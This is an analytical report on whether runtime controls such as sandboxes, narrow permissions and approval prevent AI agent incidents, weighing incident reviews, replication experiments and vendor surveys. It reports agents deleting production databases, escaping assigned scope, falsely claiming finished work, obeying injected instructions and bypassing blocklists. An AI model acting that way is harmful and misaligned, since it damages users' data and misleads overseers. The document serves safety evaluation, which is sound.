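Cyera's totals are hard to use because it defines the number 188 in two ways, first as cases of direct harm without an outside attacker and elsewhere as cases that involved production environments. The three main categories add up to 218. Cyera also lists three separate $47,000 bills from agents stuck in loops, so it may have counted one story more than once. The individual cases are still useful as examples. One loop made 2.3 million calls to an outside service in a weekend, which a spending cap could have stopped but a sandbox alone would not have.

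### Open egress and the laboratory

Bouke points to a different weakness, open egress. In 19 of the 22 incidents, the agent could send traffic out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Judging by that number alone, network rules would look like the most valuable control a company could buy.

Of the 22 incidents, 21 happened in evaluations, training or internal tests. The only one from a deployed product was the deletion of a production database in July 2025, which Bouke attributes to permissions rather than open egress. In 17 of the 19 cases that involved open egress, Bouke lists at least one other weakness, such as an exposed credential or a test target that shared its name or address with a real system.

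The two reviews are compatible when we consider the settings they cover. In Wang and colleagues' data, 21 of the 30 incidents in AI companies' evaluation environments were cases of goal overreach, in which an agent leaves its assigned scope. Among 67 incidents with coding agents, only one was goal overreach and 21 were wrong targets. A laboratory that tests hacking skills has good reason to prioritize network isolation, while a company whose coding agents hold production credentials would gain more from removing them.

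Neither review has much information on agents like the retailer's. Only five of the 199 incidents came from customer-facing agents. In two of them the agent followed planted instructions, in two it made false statements that someone relied on, and in one it had unchecked authority.

Bouke's review also supports giving agents a working stop command, which is easy to implement. In 13 incidents the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did try to abort its task, but a misconfiguration blocked the command, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

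### Which controls fit which causes

The table matches the causes of the 72 incidents with the two main kinds of runtime control. The matching is itself counterfactual coding, based on the definitions of the causes rather than a fresh reading of each case.

| Cause | Isolation | Narrower permissions or approval | What could survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target (23) | Helps if the wrong target is outside the sandbox, such as a user's home folder | Separate credentials for production; a confirmation that names the target | A mistake inside the folder or account the agent is meant to change |
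| Unchecked authority (21) | Little, because the agent uses access it was given | Limits on amounts and on publishing; approval of high-impact steps | Approval given by habit |
| Goal overreach (10) | Closes many routes out | Removes credentials and tools the agent could misuse | A flaw in the sandbox, or misuse of an approved service |
| Broken instruction (7) | Helps if the forbidden resource is out of reach | Turns the instruction into a rule | An instruction too vague to write as a rule |
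| Other causes (11) | Depends on the case | Depends on the case | False statements in a permitted message |

Wrong targets and unchecked authority account for 44 of the 72 incidents, or 61%. Isolation would prevent some of the wrong-target cases, but narrower permissions and approval are relevant to nearly all 44. A company that already runs agents in containers would therefore do less about these causes by moving to microVMs than by reviewing what its agents may delete, publish and pay.

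One incident shows how harm can get past both access limits and human approval. A user asked Anthropic's Cowork agent to reorganize documents stored in Apple's iCloud. Some of the local files were empty placeholders for documents kept online. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. The task required access to the folder, and a person might well have approved the cleanup. When Wang and colleagues recreated the case, two shipped coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, made the same mistake in all six sessions. A delay before permanent deletion, like the one Railway added after the PocketOS incident, would give the user time to recover the files.

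Both kinds of control can also miss false reports of success. Ng and colleagues reviewed 32 cases in which a model claimed that wrong, incomplete or harmful work was correct or finished. They propose that the harness accept a task as complete only when it has evidence that other software can check, such as a test result. The retailer could require a confirmation from the payment service before the agent tells a customer that the money is on its way. Ng and colleagues found such a check documented in only two of the 12 agent systems and test harnesses they examined. They acknowledge that this evidence comes too late to prevent destructive actions, which require a permission check, sandbox or approval beforehand.

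### How ROGUE-AI rebuilds an incident

Counterfactual coding relies on a coder's imagination, whereas ROGUE-AI runs an experiment. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the production database of a company called SaaStr during a code freeze, a period in which nobody was supposed to change anything. The report blamed a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. ROGUE-AI tests this explanation in four steps:

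1. AI models extract the agent's task, the alleged hazard, the harmful action and the resulting harm from the report.
2. Other models build two offline copies of the situation with invented data. In the first, running the software's tests wipes 1,206 production records. In the second, the control, the same tests use a temporary database.
3. Several current models attempt the task in both copies, usually three times each.
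4. Ordinary code inspects the final state of the database and decides whether harm occurred, because agents often misreport what they did.

The effect of the hazard on a given model is the difference between two probabilities:

*τ* = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

Wang and colleagues report that current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The result varies by model, and GPT-5.6-luna kept the records in all 60 repeated runs.

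The 108 replications cover 96 incidents. Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. This is good evidence that the hazards named in the reports can cause the harm, although in seven replications the control sessions differed in something besides the absence of the hazard.

ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 replications, but it counted a replication as successful if any model caused harm in a single session. The five current models reproduced the harm in 57 replications, and only 32 passed the statistical test. The other 39 successes came later, when the team tried older or weaker models, gave agents more turns, or restored product details missing from the reports.

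Twelve replications never reproduced the harm. Seven involved destructive commands or cloud operations, and the reports for these included the harmful command but little of what the agent had seen beforehand. Three involved agents leaving a test environment, and nothing in the task gave them a reason to take the harmful step. The last two were prompt injections that Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized as attacks and refused. The process of building replications is also unreliable in places. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals, its versions disagreed with them on five.

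### What happened when defenses were added

Wang and colleagues also ran about half of the replications with defenses taken from the reports or from vendors' fixes. For some, they then wrote a variant that caused the same harm in a different way. The table pools their results for the five models.

| Defense | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions with a variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
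| Checks on tool calls, such as approved lists, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The two columns cover different incidents, because only 25 of the 62 defended replications had a variant. The second row still gives reason for caution about lists of forbidden actions. In one replication, a check blocked the web addresses that a site had asked automated visitors to avoid. When the same data was at an address not on the list, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. Someone coding the original incident could reasonably have marked it preventable by that check.

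Whether a check works can also depend on its details. In a replication of a case where a tool changed after the user had approved it, approval tied to the tool's name allowed harm in 15 of 16 sessions, while approval tied to a fingerprint of the tool's description allowed harm in none of 16.

Confirmation's perfect score depends on a simulated user who accepted only actions that the task called for and never got tired, unlike an employee facing 400 refunds a day. Confirmation may also reduce the share of tasks completed. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation and 94 of 234 (40%) without any defense, although the other four models completed a larger share with confirmation. The task sets differed, so these figures can't settle how much confirmation affects completion.

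More informative tool results also helped. For incidents that the models had often repeated, Wang and colleagues added a warning to each result, naming the hazard and its consequence. With these warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. The other models still caused harm in up to 62% of sessions, so a warning can't replace a rule. The retailer's order lookup could return "this order belongs to another customer", and its payment service could also refuse the refund.

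### Weaknesses of counterfactual coding

Ng and colleagues coded 40 of their 52 incidents (77%) as fully preventable by a working layer of runtime controls and 11 as partly preventable. The one exception was Meta's CICERO, an AI system that played the board game Diplomacy. They attributed its behavior mainly to its internal goals.

The 40 cases don't show what share of incidents a platform like Tanzu or OpenShell would prevent. The survey covers language models in general as well as agents, and starts with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. The controls include input screening, permission checks, output filters, sandboxes and monitors, so a case can count as preventable even if a sandbox would not have helped. Ng and colleagues present the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as causal proof for each incident.

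Hindsight makes incidents look easier to prevent than they were. A reviewer who knows that an agent deleted a storage volume can imagine a rule against deleting volumes, but the company had to think of that rule beforehand. Zabolotnii's checks on a coding agent looked perfect on the cases used to correct them but missed many faults in new ones. A fairer survey would choose a policy and then apply it only to incidents reported later.

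Incident reports often leave out facts that researchers need to classify the incidents. Kumar and colleagues found no information about how controls performed in the sources for 390 of 487 records (80%), so they excluded control outcomes from their statistics. Errors also persist after better information appears. PocketOS's founder announced that the company's recent data had been recovered, but a month later, in late May, Halamish and Tokarev wrote that it was permanently lost.

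Some reports are disputed. According to press accounts, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated part of a cloud service, causing a 13-hour disruption. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and denied that AI was the cause. Ng and colleagues note the dispute, while Halamish and Tokarev present the press version as fact. Narrower permissions look like the remedy in either version, so someone classifying incidents can sometimes identify a useful control without settling the cause.

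Coders may also favor the controls they recommend. Ng and colleagues argue that safety belongs in the runtime, and they also judged whether runtime controls would have worked. Cyera sells such controls, and Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. This makes independent coding more important, though it doesn't make the judgments wrong. If two coders assigned Ng and colleagues' three labels at random in the published proportions, they would agree on about 64% of cases. Agreement with a second coder would have to be much higher than that to show that the labels are reliable.

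Incident collections also leave out successful work, so someone classifying the incidents can't tell how many legitimate requests a control would have refused.

### Prevented incidents and missing totals

Public incident collections rarely show controls that worked. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyzes 695 incidents from two public databases and excludes any case in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm. This suits a study of failures but removes the cases in which a control succeeded. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) used public GitHub issues to study coding agents. They report strong agreement among several annotators, but warn that their data probably underrepresent companies' own deployments and incidents resolved internally.

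Bouke expresses the problem as a formula. The chance *e* that an agent causes an effect outside its limits on a given attempt is

*e* = *a* × *b*

where *a* is the chance that it tries and *b* is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. Runtime controls mainly reduce *b*. Incident reports usually describe attempts that succeeded, so they can't reveal how many others a control blocked. In one experiment that Bouke cites, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. A public collection would probably have contained the three successes and none of the 20 failures.

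The mix of sources can also make a control look effective when it may not be. In Kumar and colleagues' records of generative AI agents, 8% of cases with approval-gated agents involved real harm, compared with 54% of cases with fully autonomous ones. But 23 of the 25 approval-gated cases were vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted each group in their full catalogue to have the same mix of sources, the figures were 41% and 45%. The remaining gap is based on too few real incidents with approval-gated agents to show whether approval helps.

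Totals over time have a similar problem because nobody knows how many agents were running. Wang and colleagues counted 63 eligible incidents in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026, about 2.6 times as many per month. The rate per agent fell by almost half if companies ran five times as many agents in 2026, but rose by about 30% if they ran twice as many. More thorough reporting could also account for part of the increase.

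The retailer can collect the missing numbers for its own agent by logging every refund request, every refusal and every wrong payment it later discovers. It can then estimate how often the agent tries something harmful and how often the retailer's rules fail to stop it. It would still have to check a random sample of approved refunds, since customers who receive money by mistake may not report it.

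## Surveys and data from conventional zero trust

The retailer can count its own agent's mistakes, but a company choosing a platform also needs results from other companies, both with and without one. Surveys could help because they include companies whose agents have done no harm as well as those that have had incidents. The closest comparison so far groups companies by how much access they give their AI systems, not by whether they use a runtime platform.

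### Teleport's 76% and 17%

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) found that 76% of organizations with "over-privileged" AI had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that gave AI only the access it needed. Teleport, which sells software that controls access to companies' infrastructure, hired Eleven Market Research to interview 205 security chiefs, architects and platform engineers by telephone in December 2025. They worked at organizations with at least 500 employees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that these organizations were in the United States.

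When interviewers asked how an AI system's privileges compared with those a person would get for the same task, 51% of respondents said the AI had slightly more and 19% said significantly more. This comparison doesn't measure whether the AI had more access than the task needed. An agent that checks every server overnight may need more access than any single employee, and an agent that copies an employee's permissions may get far more than it needs.

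Teleport does not give the size of its two groups, but we can estimate them. If the over-privileged group is the 70% who said "more than a person", the overall incident rate should be

0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% ≈ 58%

The survey's overall rate is 59%, so the groups probably contained about 144 and 61 organizations. Chance alone would rarely produce such a wide gap between groups of these sizes.

A bigger problem is that the report doesn't define "AI-related incident", and the 59% combines 35% who had confirmed one with 24% who only suspected one. If every suspected case were in the over-privileged group, the confirmed rates would be about 42% and 17%, a ratio of 2.5 instead of 4.5. The survey also covers more than agents. The most common use of AI among respondents was searching internal knowledge through a chat interface.

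Teleport's announcement (2026) said that over-privileged systems "drive" the higher rate, and Pitts (2026), writing for the company in *2026 Research*, said that least privilege can reduce incidents by up to 4.5 times. Another result from the same interviews gives reason to doubt these causal claims. Organizations confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the rest. Pitts suggests that confident organizations are more likely to have deployed complex agents without securing them properly. Broad access could likewise reflect heavier AI use, since a company that gives AI more work also has to give it more permissions, and more work means more chances for something to go wrong.

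Incident rates also differed by industry, at 84% in financial services and 40% in retail. Teleport found that access predicted incidents better than industry, maturity or confidence did, but it doesn't report whether access still predicts incidents when banks are compared only with other banks. An incident may also have led some respondents to decide that their AI had too much access.

Only 3% of the organizations, about six, had automated prevention that governed AI systems while they ran. Six would be too few to show whether runtime controls work, even without these other problems.

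### What counts as an incident

Other surveys put the share of companies that have had an incident anywhere from 47% to 88%. The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents and online services. Cequence Security's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned* describes the sample, and SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) gives fuller results. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) presents a survey that the agent security company Zenity funded and helped write. OODA Loop reports the results of a survey by Gravitee. Box, which sells software for managing company files, reports the results of its own survey in *Control* (2026).

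| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share of organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleport | 205 infrastructure and security leaders | A confirmed or suspected AI-related incident | 59% |
| EMA for Cequence | 202 leaders at organizations with 1,000 or more employees | An agent acted outside its intended scope, including near-misses | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
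| Gravitee | 919 executives and practitioners | A confirmed or suspected agent security incident in the past year | 88% |
| Box | Organizations in its 2026 survey | An AI tool showed someone content they should not have been able to see | 49% |

By the strictest measure, the figure is only 29%, the share of organizations in the EMA survey that had an out-of-scope action with measurable impact, such as lost money or exposed data. Another 36% caught one before it did damage. SecureWorld introduces both figures as shares of the 65%, but they add up to 65%, so they must be shares of the whole sample.

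Secondary sources tend to drop survey definitions when they repeat the results. *82% of execs think they're protected. here's the gap*, a blog post about the Gravitee survey, specifies "confirmed or suspected" incidents, whereas OODA Loop refers simply to incidents. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of organizations had seen agents exceed their permissions, and 8% of respondents said this never happened. Zenity's chief executive then called violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which counts everyone who didn't rule them out. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the evidence that agent platforms record, avoids headline statistics for this reason. It notes that reported shares of companies with agents in production range from 11% to 57.3%.

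EMA may already have the data for a better comparison, because it asked companies both about incidents and about when they check an agent's authorization. About 69 companies (34.2%) check when the agent attempts an action, much as a runtime platform does. Neither Cequence Security nor SecureWorld gives separate incident rates for those 69 and the other 133.

### IBM's 97%

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) reports that 97% of organizations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls, a figure security companies often repeat. The Ponemon Institute carried out the study, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analyzed it. Ponemon interviewed people at 600 organizations that had a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The study defined a breach as an event that potentially put confidential records at risk, and included only breaches of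 2,960 to 113,620 records.

Of the 600 organizations, 13%, or about 78, reported that an incident involving an AI model or application had led to a breach. The 97% is a share of those 78. We can't learn anything about risk from it unless we also know how many organizations without such a breach lacked the controls.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 companies had an AI-related breach, and 97 of those 100 lacked access controls. The table shows what this would mean for three possible shares of companies without controls.

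| Share of all companies without controls | Risk without controls | Risk with controls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97 of 8,000 = 1.21% | 3 of 2,000 = 0.15% | 8.1 |
| 97% | 97 of 9,700 = 1% | 3 of 300 = 1% | 1 |
| 99% | 97 of 9,900 = 0.98% | 3 of 100 = 3% | 0.33 |

The same 97% is thus compatible with controls that cut the risk by seven-eighths, controls that do nothing, and controls that go along with three times the risk. If *a* is the share without controls among companies with an AI-related breach and *b* is the share among all companies, the ratio is

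*R* = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

Deloitte's survey can't supply *b* because it measures governance, which includes audit trails and rules about human approval and isn't the same thing as access control. It found that about 80% of organizations lacked mature governance for agents, which would make the ratio about eight. IBM's 2025 report puts the share of organizations without AI governance policies at 63% in one place and 87% in another, which would give ratios of 19 and 5.

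IBM's 2026 study allows a better calculation. IBM (2026) describes a new sample of 602 organizations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 21% of them, or about 126, had a security incident involving an AI model or application. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of the organizations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls, while 40% of all organizations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. Taking the other 60% as *b* gives

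*R* = (0.92 / 0.08) ÷ (0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 7.7

About 32% of the organizations without controls had an AI-related breach, compared with about 4% of those with them. This comparison is much better evidence than the 97% alone, but it depends on only about ten breached organizations that had controls. The word "proper" may also have affected the answers, because someone whose AI has just been breached is likely to judge the controls inadequate. If 20 of the breached organizations counted as lacking proper controls were also among the 40% that used some controls, the ratio of the two breach rates would fall to about 2.

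Every organization in the sample had suffered a breach, so the ratio of 7.7 compares how often a breach involved AI, not how often companies were breached. If companies with AI access controls have half as many breaches of all kinds as other companies, the true ratio is about 15. If they have twice as many, perhaps because they are larger, it is about 4.

These controls, which Emerging Europe says include role-based access and multifactor authentication, are also more basic than a runtime platform's. The result supports restricting who can reach an AI system but provides little evidence on whether to check each action a running agent takes. IBM warned in 2025 that its sample was not statistical, so nobody can calculate a margin of error, and that it was probably biased toward organizations with more mature security.

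### Why companies with better controls may report more incidents

In Box's survey, 60% of the organizations furthest ahead with AI reported an exposure incident, compared with 46% of those at an early stage. Box's explanation is that advanced organizations run more agents, connect them to more systems, and are better at noticing problems. Of the early-stage respondents, 28% knew of no incident or had never checked for one.

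The number of agents a company runs can outweigh the effect of a control. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, and a runtime platform halves that to 0.5%. A company with ten agents and no platform has about a 10% chance of at least one incident, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10. A company with 100 agents on the platform has a 39% chance, because 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39. A survey that records only whether each company had an incident would make the platform look harmful, even though it halves the risk from each agent.

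Better logging has a similar effect. Suppose the retailer's agent makes 20 harmful mistakes a year and staff notice 30% of them, so they record six. If a new platform halves the mistakes to ten and its logs let staff find 90%, they record nine. Box found that 73% of the most advanced organizations claimed comprehensive visibility into employees' use of AI with company content, against 17% of early-stage ones, so differences in detection could be large. But they probably don't explain everything, because the most advanced organizations were also nearly twice as likely to report a significant incident (32% against 17%), which is harder to miss.

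Careful management biases the comparison the other way. A company that limits its agents' permissions probably also patches its servers, trains its staff and tests its backups, so it might have fewer incidents even if the limits did nothing. This could explain part of Teleport's gap and part of the ratio in IBM's data. A company that has barely started with AI could also appear in Teleport's least-privilege group, because a chat tool that searches documents needs little access.

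To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare incidents per task at companies with similar agents and similar ways of finding incidents. A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish one mistake from 500.

### How often the controls act

Logs from a running system avoid some of these problems because they record actions. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) reports on Governor, a rule engine added to a production agent system on March 31, 2026. At least one rule fired in 193 of the 246 runs recorded afterwards, or 78%. At that rate, rules would fire on about 314 of the retailer's 400 daily refund requests. The count doesn't show how many of the 193 runs would have ended badly, so the rules could be useful or oversensitive.

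The researchers had also recorded 101 runs in the four days before Governor started. They acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison is not a randomized trial. The tasks may have changed, the user may have learned to work differently, and other parts of the system may have improved. The retailer could run a stronger test by turning a new rule on for a random half of its tickets and checking the refunds in both halves.

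Surveys suggest that automatic blocking is uncommon, though they describe companies' policies and not individual requests. The Paypers reports on a second Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by Token Security, which sells identity controls for agents. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents require human approval, 24% require a log entry and only 11% block the action automatically. In Teleport's interviews, 43% said AI changed their infrastructure without human review at least once a month.

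Many agents also run where a platform can't detect them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, 82% of enterprises in the Token Security survey had unknown agents in their environments. In the Zenity survey, 54% had between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. SecureWorld reports that 47% of EMA's respondents could not reliably list all the agents they had deployed.

This makes survey results harder to interpret. Suppose an employee at the retailer connects a personal agent to the customer database and the agent deletes some records. The retailer would truthfully report that it uses a runtime platform and that an agent caused an incident, though the platform never handled the request. For a buyer, the finding means that a platform can't reduce incidents among agents that employees run elsewhere unless the company also blocks those agents' access to its systems.

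### Insurance claims and ordinary zero trust

Companies have used zero trust for employees and ordinary software for much longer than for agents, so insurers have had time to collect claims. *Zero Trust Security Reduces Cyber Insurance Claims* (2025), from the security company Zscaler, presents an analysis of such data from Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker. Researchers looked at eight years of cyber incidents and estimated that wide use of zero trust could have reduced losses by up to 31%. Zscaler puts the potential saving at up to $465 billion a year worldwide.

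The researchers estimated which past losses zero trust could have prevented. Despite the announcement's title, they did not show that companies with zero trust made fewer claims. Their method is a form of counterfactual coding and has the same problem of hindsight. They also assumed that the companies would have practiced good security in other respects. Zscaler sells zero-trust services. The figure of "up to" 31% is the top of the range, and even at that level more than two-thirds of the losses would still have occurred.

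If $465 billion is 31% of annual losses, the total must be about $1.5 trillion, far more than anyone could establish from insurance claims alone. The dollar estimate therefore also assumes that a result from insured incidents holds for companies that may have no insurance and quite different security.

A second figure, cited by Zscaler, does compare companies. In claims data from the insurer Coalition, organizations using perimeter products such as firewalls and virtual private networks (VPNs) were up to 12 times as likely to report a claim. Attackers often break in through flaws in these products, so the products may well cause part of the difference. But a company without a VPN hasn't necessarily adopted zero trust. It might be a small firm that keeps all its files with a cloud provider and has few machines of its own to attack. Twelve times is also the maximum, and Zscaler sells an alternative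 to firewalls and VPNs.

This evidence applies best to attacks that would look much the same without an agent. If someone steals the refund agent's payment key, narrow permissions and a check on each connection limit what the thief can do, much as they would if the key belonged to an ordinary program. These controls also limit an intruder who takes over one server and tries to reach others.

The claims analysis concerns cyber attacks, so it carries over poorly to an agent's own mistakes. Most of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected outside tests involved no attacker. The retailer wouldn't file a claim over a $40 refund to the wrong customer, so even perfect insurance data would omit many of its agent's mistakes.

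Some companies that sell zero trust also argue that the older form is insufficient. In Help Net Security's *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security* (2026), an interview sponsored by Teleport, the company's Chris Webber says that checking identity at separate points doesn't suit agents that act continuously and may drift from their goal. He adds that actions that are harmless one by one can be "collectively destructive", as with a flood of small fraudulent refunds. Teleport sells a runtime meant to address these gaps, so it has an interest in the argument. If Webber is right, Teleport and its competitors can't rely on the record of conventional zero trust to show that their agent platforms work.
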